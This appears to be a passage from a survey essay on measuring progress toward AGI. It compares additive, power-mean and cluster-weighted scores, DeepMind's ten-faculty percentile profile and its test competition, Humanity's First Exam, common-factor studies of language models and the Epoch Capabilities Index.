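A language model's weights usually stay fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing lasting from its users. Developers get around this by giving the model a very long text, such as a complete record of a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength in one area (here, working memory) to compensate for a serious weakness in another. They say it is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Their other main example is letting a model search for facts it can't reliably recall. They warn that anyone who mistakes such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

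They also compare a mind to an engine, in which the weakest parts limit the power of the whole. They write that a system scoring 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore think the total score could be misleading on its own and recommend publishing the ten separate scores with it.

This doesn't fit well with the scoring method, which adds up the points. A complete lack of long-term storage lowers the total by only ten points, like a missing component in the additive system of the earlier toy model. If the weakest part set the limit, GPT-5 would score close to zero.

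The group acknowledges that abilities depend on one another and that many of its tests require several at once. Understanding a film, for example, takes hearing, sight and working memory. Khoja and Hiscott describe how such dependence affected scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of visual patterns. Leading models did worse than most people when shown the patterns, but when testers described the same patterns in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. GPT-5 may therefore have lost some of its reasoning points because of poor vision, which also lowers its scores for working memory and speed. Better vision alone could raise four of the ten scores together. Such a rise would show only that several tests require the same ability, though an observer might mistake it for synergy.

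### What an average assumes

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the points at all. Anyone who takes an ordinary average assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another (compensability). Fourati thinks a general intelligence needs adequate competence in every essential ability. He cites engineered systems that are only as good as their worst component, and psychological research in which limits on working memory or mental speed held back people's reasoning.

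His alternative uses a family of averages called power means. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, then

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula is the arithmetic mean. When p is 0, the formula is undefined and is replaced by the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When p is −1, the formula is the harmonic mean, and as p falls further, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. For two scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18.

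Fourati calculates the score for every exponent p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve, which he calls the area under the curve. A system that was equally good at everything would have a flat curve, so this averaging wouldn't lower its score.

A single score of zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, whatever the other nine scores are. To prevent this, Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of 0.0001 percent of full marks. The last column of the table shows his calculation for GPT-5 redone with a floor of 1 percent.

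| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5, floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 52% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% | 39% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Area under the curve | 7% | 24% | 36% |

GPT-5 is about a quarter of the way to 100 percent on Fourati's measure, rather than more than halfway. He considers even this figure optimistic, because Hendrycks and colleagues also used ordinary averages within each domain. For example, GPT-5 earned 7 of 10 points for reasoning despite earning none for adapting to an unstated rule. A weighted geometric mean of the parts would reduce its reasoning score from 70 to 19 percent.

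### How much depends on one zero

Raising the floor from 0.0001 to 1 percent more than doubles GPT-5's geometric mean, from 16 to 39 percent. Yet hardly anyone could tell a system at one floor from a system at the other. Testers would need about a million questions to distinguish a competence of 0.0001 percent from none. The result also depends on the units. Fourati's formula, as printed, uses scores out of 100 and a floor of 0.000001, which would give a geometric mean of 10 percent. His published 16 percent requires the same floor on a scale from 0 to 1.

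The floor works like the 0.3 in the earlier toy model, where each missing component multiplied performance by that amount. With Fourati's floor, scoring zero instead of full marks in one domain multiplies the geometric mean by 0.25. With a floor of 1 percent, it multiplies the mean by 0.63. A researcher who chooses the floor therefore chooses how steeply a missing ability lowers the score, which is the point in dispute.

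Almost all of GPT-5's drop in score comes from long-term memory storage. Unevenness among the other nine domains makes little difference. Their arithmetic mean is 64 percent, their geometric mean 59 percent and their harmonic mean 54 percent.

How memory is divided into domains affects the score about as much as the floor does. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that CHC theory has one broad ability for both storing and retrieving long-term memories. Merging the storage and retrieval domains accordingly replaces GPT-5's zero with their average, 20 percent, and raises its geometric mean from 16 to 55 percent.

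The same sensitivity affects measured progress. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 percent for storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 58 to 61 percent, but its geometric mean would jump from 16 to 55 percent. He takes this as a sign that small improvements in the weakest abilities can greatly improve the whole. But the jump follows from the formula, and would appear even if the new memory helped only on memory tests.

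Fourati's measure can't show whether abilities depend on each other because its only inputs are the ten scores. Two systems with exactly GPT-5's profile would both score 24 percent, even if adding long-term memory would improve reasoning and planning in one and nothing else in the other. Someone would have to change one ability and see what happens to the others to tell the two systems apart.

The two published profiles contain a little evidence of this kind. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points and mathematics from 4 to 10 while long-term storage stayed at zero, so a lack of storage wasn't what had held those abilities back. This counts against a dependence so strong that the other abilities could do little without memory. It is still compatible with a weaker dependence, in which a lack of memory mainly spoils work that takes weeks, because short tests of separate abilities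 would not reveal that.

### Whether other benchmarks agree

Fourati argues that his scores match results on hard reasoning tests better than the arithmetic mean does. On ARC-AGI-2, the second set of grid puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent. Both results are closer to his score of 24 for GPT-5 than to the mean of 58. GPT-4 scored about 6 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, which is close to the 7 he gives it.

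This is very weak evidence. Fourati compares each model with a different benchmark, so each comparison is a single pair of numbers, which can't show that two measures rise and fall together. The result also depends on the choice of benchmark. His appendix lists 17 scores for GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, ranging from 1 percent on one set of contest mathematics to 94 percent on another. Its score of 61.6 percent on a test of long documents would have supported the arithmetic mean instead.

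The match with ARC-AGI-2 also seems to have been temporary. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.5 had reached 85 percent on those puzzles by April 2026. If it still had no long-term storage, its score on Fourati's measure could not exceed about 38 percent, even with full marks in the other nine domains. There was never much reason to expect the two scores to agree, since the psychometric and skill-learning approaches to AGI measure different quantities, as Aguilera Briones says.

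Fourati's measure works better when no score is near zero. He also applied it to the 17 benchmarks, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 23 percent on each. The model's arithmetic mean was 72 percent and its area under the curve was 67 percent, so the penalty for unevenness was modest and the floor had no effect. Fourati adds that we can't describe a system with a bottleneck in an essential ability as having achieved some fraction of AGI, only as having developed unevenly. If he is right, his own figure of 24 percent doesn't measure how close a system is to AGI either.

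### Intelligence as a cluster

Reynolds has two complaints about the original score. The first is that equal weights penalize a lack of long-term memory no more than slowness, though only the lack of memory stops a system from building on experience. The second is that testers measure each ability only once, so they can't tell a lasting ability from one that fails as soon as conditions change.

His alternative borrows an idea from the philosophy of biology. The members of a species share many features, but no single feature makes an animal a member. Mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep the features together. Philosophers call such a group a homeostatic property cluster. Reynolds suggests that intelligence is also such a cluster, made up of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working together under strain. For example, a person whose working memory suffers under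 stress may compensate by concentrating on what matters most or relying on familiar knowledge. On this view, a system could have every ability on the list and still fall short because it lacked the stabilizing mechanisms.

The abilities in a cluster need not be equally important, and Reynolds distinguishes three ways in which one can be central:

- **Structural centrality:** other abilities build on it, as lasting knowledge builds on memory storage.
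- **Impact centrality:** damaging it harms performance in many other domains.
- **Stabilizing centrality:** improving it makes the whole system more reliable.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, losing mental speed may make a system worse at many things, even though little else builds on it and more of it doesn't make abilities last longer.

Ideally, the weights would come from experiments on AI systems. Until those exist, Reynolds would calculate each weight as

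weight = λ × (link with g in people) + (1 − λ) × (structural centrality)

with λ between 0.6 and 0.9, and would publish the range of totals that results. His illustrative weights run from 14 percent for reasoning to 6 percent for speed.

These weights give long-term storage only 7 percent, less than it gets under the equal weighting he criticizes, and they raise GPT-5's total from 58 to 65 percent. But g describes differences among people, nearly all of whom can form new memories. An ability may be essential even if it does little to predict who scores highest. Changing the weights also still lets high scores elsewhere compensate for a missing ability, since a complete lack of storage can never lower the total by more than its weight.

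### The experiments that would set the weights

Reynolds proposes two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers impair one ability and measure the damage to the rest. They might add noise to memory storage, restrict the number of reasoning steps or slow the system down. The ability's impact is the average loss in the other domains divided by the size of the impairment. If cutting working memory by 30 points lowered the other nine domains by 12 points on average, its impact would be 0.4. If the same cut in speed lowered the other domains by 3 points on average, its impact would be 0.1.

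In the second kind of experiment, researchers improve one ability, perhaps by adding a memory module, and check whether the system becomes more stable. They would use the results to add a third term, for stabilizing centrality, to the formula for the weights. They would then choose the balance among the three terms that best predicted success in real use, such as on long tasks. Impact centrality has no term of its own, which is odd because the first kind of experiment measures it.

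These experiments could provide direct evidence that abilities depend on one another, which Fourati's calculation lacks. They would not by themselves establish synergy, because an ability that all the others rely on would have a high impact even if it gained nothing from them. To test for synergy, researchers would have to change abilities in pairs, as in Goertzel's plan.

Reynolds measures stability in three ways. In the first, testers repeat the whole battery after a delay, either rewording the questions or removing the system's outside aids, and check whether its strengths and weaknesses keep the same pattern. They also report the change in its average score, because a system that became half as good at everything would still have the same pattern.

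The second test measures lasting learning. Testers teach the system something new, then ask about it one, three and seven days later in fresh sessions, without notes from earlier sessions. If it scored 80 percent at first and then 60, 40 and 20, it retained 75, 50 and 25 percent of what it had learned, or half on average. The third test tracks the system's errors over several attempts at a hard problem and gives a higher score for steady improvement.

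Reynolds combines the three results with a geometric mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.55, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.67. Reynolds's measure is therefore sensitive to near-zero scores, as Fourati's is, and uses a similar tiny floor.

Reynolds also makes predictions that could prove him wrong. He predicts that, among models that reason equally well at first, those with poor lasting learning will do much worse on new reasoning problems three days later. This looks likely to fail, because a model whose weights don't change should solve new problems about as well after three days, even if it remembers nothing from the first session. By Reynolds's own standard, that result would count against his view of how reasoning depends on memory. A more promising prediction is that better lasting learning should improve planning and the use of tools more than it improves speed or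 the recall of single facts. Testing this would give evidence for or against a specific dependence of planning and tool use on lasting learning.

### Where a system ends and its aids begin

Reynolds offers a test for the workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues call contortions. Testers weaken an outside aid, then remove it. In his invented example, two systems both score 80 percent on retrieval with their aids in place. One falls to 45 percent when the aid is weakened and 20 percent when it is removed, so the aid replaced an ability the system lacked. The other falls only to 70 and then 65 percent, so the aid extended an ability it had, as a notebook does for a person.

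*a bad definition of agi* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects testing an AI with parts switched off. It objects that the framework treats a search tool as a workaround but not the written reasoning that GPT-5 could use during the tests, even though that reasoning also uses a strength in writing to improve logic. It argues that cost can't be the criterion, since training a language model is also enormously expensive. The post then imagines an AI made of four parts that are each stupid alone but together as capable as a person. A tester who disabled one part would conclude that this AI was not an AGI.

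The objection about where to draw the line is a good one, because Reynolds's test shows how much a system relies on a part but not whether the part belongs to it. Removing part of a brain can also cause a collapse, but that doesn't mean the person was cheating. The same problem arose with ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra's score depended on whether it could keep its earlier reasoning. The imagined AI is a weaker objection, because testers could grade all four parts together as one system. It also doesn't refute someone who claims only that a system with full marks is an AGI, not that every possible AGI would get full marks.

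### Whether human tests fit machines

Some scientists doubt that there is a general intelligence to measure. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan thinks AI researchers are often overconfident about measuring intelligence in machines. Neither was responding to the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept much of this criticism, because their ten scores would still be informative if g were only a statistical summary.

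Construct validity is harder to establish for machines, because a high score may reveal less about a machine's other abilities than about a person's. A model might pass a test of story recall, for example, but fail to remember what a customer asked for. The paper treats success on any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient, and it defines each ability by a description of the task, so that graders can bring in better tests when a model finds a shortcut. This helps with weak tests, but it doesn't show that the ten domains are the right ones for machines. The paper acknowledges that other collections of tasks and other weights could be reasonable.

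CHC theory's domains are based on how people's test scores vary together. Researchers could check whether the same domains appear in AI by giving the full battery to many models and seeing whether their scores fall into the same groups. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, explains why the results would be hard to interpret. Psychologists test people drawn from a natural population, whereas companies build each model to improve on earlier ones, train their models on much of the same text and aim for known benchmarks. Later models therefore do better than earlier ones on nearly everything, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the underlying abilities are unrelated.

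## Google DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

Five months after the ten-domain AGI score appeared, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system ten separate scores and no total. Each score would show how the system compares with a sample of people. The researchers think that earlier measures, including Chollet's and the AGI score, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. One of them, Shane Legg, came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book of Goertzel's, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

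Google DeepMind presented the forerunner of this scheme, Levels of AGI, in 2023. It rated systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. A "competent" system would match at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. Levels of AGI named the stages on the way to AGI but didn't supply the tests needed to place a system in one.

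### Eight building blocks and two combinations

The 2026 framework divides intelligence into eight basic faculties and two composite ones, in which several basic faculties work together.

| Faculty | What it covers | One ability on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from the environment | Counting the objects in a scene |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or computer actions | Controlling a robot's body |
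| Attention | Concentrating on what matters | Ignoring distracting sights or sounds |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Picking up a task by watching someone do it |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | Remembering to get milk when at the store |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation for what one has observed |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
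| Executive functions | Directing thought and action toward goals | Suppressing a habitual response |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding effective solutions in particular domains | Coming up with a new scientific hypothesis |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Working out what someone else believes |

Burnell and colleagues drew the list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including brain imaging and studies of patients. It covers what a system can do, not how the system does it. Unlike the AGI score, it includes control of a body, so a robot's skill in a kitchen would count. It leaves out speed because speed also depends on hardware and network connections, but the group would measure speed alongside every faculty. Less obvious entries include forgetting outdated information and deceiving others.

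The group calls the list a starting point. Some human abilities may not matter for machines, and machines already have some abilities that people lack, such as perceiving a scene by lidar. The group's working hypothesis is that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

### From task scores to percentiles

Testers would first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because a quirk of one format, such as multiple choice, may raise a system's score.

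A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. They want a wide range of people, but they also want to predict performance in situations that require adult knowledge and some formal schooling.

Finally, testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. If it scores higher than 840 of 1,000 people on memory, it is at the 84th percentile for memory. The ten percentiles make up its cognitive profile. The group doesn't combine them because a total could hide the strengths and weaknesses the profile is meant to show.

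Part of the problem of weights remains, because testers still have to merge many tasks into one score for each faculty. They can do this by simple aggregation or with item response theory, a set of statistical methods that account for how hard each question is. They also have to report the uncertainty, which can be large because the same AI system may give very different answers when it repeats a task.

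Percentiles have another drawback for measuring partial progress. Suppose people's scores on a set of learning tasks follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation of 5.

| System's score | Percentile |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 2 |
| 65 | 16 |
| 70 | 50 |
| 75 | 84 |
| 80 | 98 |

A system that improves from 20 to 55 points barely rises above the bottom of the human range, but another 25 points take it past nearly everyone. Steady improvement would therefore look like a long failure followed by a sudden jump, even with generous partial credit on every task and no synergy. Testers would need to publish the raw scores as well to track the progress of a partly built system.

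### One made-up profile

The paper's profiles are hypothetical and illustrate what the results could look like. Here is another invented profile, for a system whose designers are proudest of its reasoning.

| Faculty | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Perception | 35 |
| Generation | 88 |
| Attention | 60 |
| Learning | 22 |
| Memory | 91 |
| Reasoning | 97 |
| Metacognition | 41 |
| Executive functions | 58 |
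| Problem solving | 94 |
| Social cognition | 72 |

By the paper's standard, this system has significant weaknesses, because it is below the human median in perception, learning and metacognition. Its users can expect trouble in at least some real situations, and its developers know which faculties to examine first. But if each percentile has a margin of error of ten points either way, the system may also be below the median in executive functions, and may be above it in metacognition.

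The system's ten percentiles average 66, and it beats the median in seven of the ten faculties, but neither result shows that it is 66 or 70 percent of the way to AGI. Its percentile of 22 for learning also doesn't mean that it learns 22 percent as well as a person. The profile doesn't show how hard the weaknesses would be to fix.

If the developers did fix them, and the system scored just above the median in all ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues would say that it matched the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the system would not match half the sample in all ten at once. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only about 9 percent of people are below the median in all ten, and another 9 percent are above it in all ten. The other 82 percent would be better than the system at some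 things and worse at others. So a system can score below the median in some faculties and still be more evenly capable than most people.

The paper's highest standard, the 99th percentile in every faculty, doesn't have this problem. At most 1 percent of people could beat such a system in any given faculty, so at most 10 percent could beat it in at least one of the ten. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

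### Isolated tasks for faculties that interact

Under the protocol, each task should isolate one faculty, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. But the group also writes that the basic faculties "interact, overlap, work together, and build on one another", and cites process overlap theory, which attributes correlations between scores on different mental tests to the processes those tests share.

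These positions are compatible if isolation is a matter of degree. A tester can make the words in a memory task easy to read and the answers easy to give, so that most of the differences in score come from memory. But this is difficult for several abilities on the group's list. The group lists working memory under executive functions, but it also draws on memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Psychologists often count control of attention as an executive function. Burnell and colleagues concede that learning and memory may be hard to separate too. If a system fails a single test on a new fact a week after seeing it, the tester can't tell whether the system never learned the fact or later forgot it.

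One fault can therefore lower several percentiles at once, just as poor vision may have lowered GPT-5's scores in several of the ten domains. The ten numbers in a profile may thus provide fewer than ten separate pieces of information.

The two composite faculties are meant to show how well a system combines the other eight, and they capture some of that interaction. Two systems could both be at the 70th percentile in all eight basic faculties, but one at the 75th percentile in problem solving and the other at the 20th. Unless the basic tests have missed something, the second system is bad at using its abilities together, a weakness that the eight basic scores don't measure.

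Someone who believes in cognitive synergy would still want to know which combination of faculties had failed. Eight faculties have 28 possible pairs and 247 possible combinations of two or more, and the composites test only a small, unspecified selection of these. A high composite score is also ambiguous, because a system might solve a problem by remembering the solution to a similar one.

The protocol's bigger omission is that a final score doesn't show whether one process helped another that was stuck. Testing for that causal effect would require experiments like the ones Goertzel and Reynolds proposed, whereas the protocol only describes a system at one point in time. Isolated tasks may also be too easy to reveal synergy, because a single process can handle a small enough task without help.

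The framework could still help test the 2011 argument. If general intelligence depends on strong synergy, a partly built system should do much better on isolated tasks than on composite ones, and its composite scores should stay low until most of the basic faculties are in place. Researchers could check this by comparing the profiles of successive versions of the same system.

### Testing a model or everything around it

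A modern AI product is usually a language model together with instructions, tools and sometimes other models. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product as one system, because companies often don't disclose how their products work and the components may be hard to separate. Testing the model alone would also reveal little about how the product behaves in use. The group adds that the human brain has modules too, and nobody tests them one at a time to decide whether a person is intelligent.

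The group admits that this has awkward results. The same model counts as more intelligent when engineers build better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 with and without its earlier reasoning shows how much the surrounding software can affect a result.

Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of how well it remembers historical events, it can look up every answer, and the test measures its ability to search. Burnell and colleagues recommend that the people in the sample at least have the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory, because the people can search too. To measure memory, testers have to take the search tool away from both the system and the people, and then they are no longer testing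 the system that customers use.

One solution would be to publish both results. The score with tools would be more useful to someone deciding whether to use the product, and the score without them would be a better measure of memory.

Even a perfect set of scores might not predict how well a system does on the job. Burnell and colleagues think each faculty should matter, for good theoretical reasons. A system that can't plan, for example, would probably struggle with long tasks. But they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual work.

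### The competition

Google DeepMind didn't have all the tests it needed, so it offered prizes for them. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the announcement on Google's blog, invited entries for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants could build their tests on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests, from March 17 to April 16. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries for each faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

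Turn Bench, a set of simple games, was one of the winners in executive functions. In *Farm Games*, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of Turn Bench's two makers, describes a game in which Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. The model wrote that this was a critical mistake, then wrote that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building.

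That failure fits the description of poor cognitive flexibility quite well. *Battle Games* is harder to interpret. Teams of three creatures fight, and the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn, then wasted turns rechecking worse ones. By the time it committed, around turn 13, the strengths had reversed, and it failed to adapt. The post attributes this to both weak working memory and inflexibility. Both are executive functions, so the game may still measure the right faculty, but it doesn't isolate either ability.

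All five people who tried *Battle Games* found it trivial, which is good evidence that the game is easy for humans. But five people are far too few for a meaningful percentile, because a system could only be at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100.

The same pair also entered the metacognition track. They were wary of asking a model how confident it is, because it might report sensible percentages without using them in its decisions. The post suggests making the model bet instead. If a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3 and abstaining costs nothing, answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. The model's choices would then reveal its confidence, provided it tries to maximize its expected winnings. A cautious model would abstain too often and look underconfident even if it knew its own limits perfectly. The bet therefore also measures the model's attitude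 to risk, which Burnell and colleagues class as a tendency rather than a faculty.

The post is also one of the more useful criticisms of the effort, since its author had just won a prize for taking part. A model's score depends on both its ability and how well the instructions draw that ability out, so no single wording of a task measures the ability cleanly. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test scores to their success at work, but there is very little such evidence for language models. The post says that Turn Bench does not closely resemble real work, and that its results have not been shown to hold when the wording changes. The post's author also finds it odd to say that language models have cognitive abilities, though that worry matters less for a framework concerned only with what systems can do.

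GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty, won one of the four grand prizes, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. This opinion piece also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that an AI had obviously written another winning entry. It gives no evidence beyond the complaints, and an AI-written test could still be good. Still, the complaints are a reminder that a prize jury is not a substitute for the independent auditors the framework calls for.

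Some entrants published scores for real models. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry on metacognition, gave seven models 100 questions each in three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58, and Google's small open model Gemma-3-27B came last with 0.30. The leaderboard compares the models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether 0.58 is above or below the human median. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) splits the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy into five parts, and warns that the result is not a validated scale of metacognition.

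As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete ten-faculty profile of a real model, so the scheme can't yet show how far any system has progressed.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In November, a team that included three of the framework's authors released a narrower test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It asks models 544 elementary questions about texts and pictures, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. The exam uses its own 20 categories instead of the ten faculties.

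In a pilot with 500 questions, the team found that questions in broad categories often tested several skills at once, so it switched to much finer categories and wrote each new question to target a single ability. Even this doesn't fully isolate abilities. One question in the color identification category asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in order. A model that gets it wrong may have identified the colors correctly but misread a word or counted to the wrong letter.

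Unlike the framework, the exam tests models without tools, so that the results reflect the model and not the software around it. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it consistently gets all four right. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of individual questions correctly but passed only 85.8 percent of the families on average. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, with 92.4 percent.

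Most of the drop from individual questions to families follows from the scoring. If a model has a 97 percent chance of getting each question right and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The strictness is deliberate, because someone who relies on a model unsupervised needs it to be right every time. The scores also understate how well models do on easy questions in general, because the team kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in a trial.

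Errors in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Longer reasoning helped the models much less with pictures than with text.

This is roughly the opposite of the pattern we would expect from strong synergy. Leading models do very well at some of the hardest composite tasks, such as competitive programming, while a basic faculty remains unreliable. A defender of synergy could fairly answer that programming problems are given as text and don't require good vision. But then how much the faculties depend on one another varies with the task, and a system can make a lot of measurable progress on tasks that don't need its weakest faculty.

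## Single scales of progress: common factors and task length

Google DeepMind keeps its ten scores separate, but other researchers have tried to place every model on one continuous scale. If Goertzel and Wigmore were right, this should be hard, because partly built systems should cluster near the bottom. Two such scales now exist. One combines scores from many benchmarks, and the other uses the length of the tasks a model can complete.

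### Scores that go together

A single scale makes most sense if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, as people do. In the discussion of Goertzel and Wigmore's essay, Tim Tyler called testing intelligence a solved problem. Goertzel answered "Absolutely not", because AI programs need not show this correlation between tests, and those of 2011 didn't.

Language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyzed 591 models and 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in typical human samples. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average λ, the weight of the general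 factor in a test, of 0.81. Squaring λ gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, here about 66 percent.

More recent studies, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), report even larger shares.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation due to the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
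| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable. Krakauer used principal components, a method in which the first component always accounts for at least 20 percent of the variation in five tests, even if the tests are unrelated. With 12 tests, the minimum is 8 percent.

One factor also doesn't capture everything. Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a harder general-knowledge test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that a single factor fitted leaderboard scores well but left some correlations between tests unexplained. Among models with the same level of the general factor, those that did better on a common-sense test tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which checks factual accuracy. Ryan Burnell and colleagues had earlier studied 29 models and identified three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core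 language modeling.

### What the common factor might be

Ilić and Gignac suspected that their factor was somewhat inflated, because the 12 tests were more alike than those in a typical human battery. Models' scores also lack the noise that tiredness and lapses in concentration add to people's scores. Larger models scored higher on the factor, but Ilić and Gignac left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

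Model size alone could produce a strong common factor. Suppose scores for history and arithmetic each have a correlation of 0.9 with a model's size, and nothing else connects them. The two scores will then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, across all models, by the same rule Spearman used for g, but the correlation will be zero among models of equal size. Krakauer pointed to shared training data and the all-round improvement of newer models, which could have the same effect.

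Cognitive synergy would produce a common factor too, since processes that help one another should improve together. So the correlations can't establish whether abilities depend on each other. They do show that Goertzel's remark no longer holds for the leading kind of AI. It still holds for narrow programs. If researchers added a chess test and Deep Blue to one of these samples, Deep Blue would weaken the correlations between chess and the other tests, because it would score very high at chess and zero at everything else.

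### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses these correlations to compare models that never took the same test. Most benchmarks are too hard for one generation of models and too easy for a later one, so none of them covers the whole period. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) joins them together by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

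expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The slope determines how fast scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 1, an easy one with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 3. An old model scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. A newer model scores 95 percent on the easy one and 50 percent on the hard one, so its capability is 3. The latest model has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 95 percent, so its capability is 6. The oldest and latest models have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared because the newer model took both. In practice, Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from a large table of results.

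The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch sets the units for its published index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 75 would not mean that a model is half as capable as GPT-5.

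Capability on this scale has risen in roughly a straight line over time, although the formula doesn't include dates or computing power. Epoch estimates the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

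Steady progress on the index can again look like a jump on a single benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 per point and a model is 42 points below the benchmark's difficulty, so it scores 1.5 percent. If its successors gain 14 points a year, they score 6, 20, 50 and 80 percent over the next four years.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have gained capability about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit a single step up at Claude Mythos with an unchanged pace otherwise, though the public models alone could be read that way. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. An acceleration with that cause is different from the jump Goertzel predicted,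 which was supposed to come from completing the parts of a mind.

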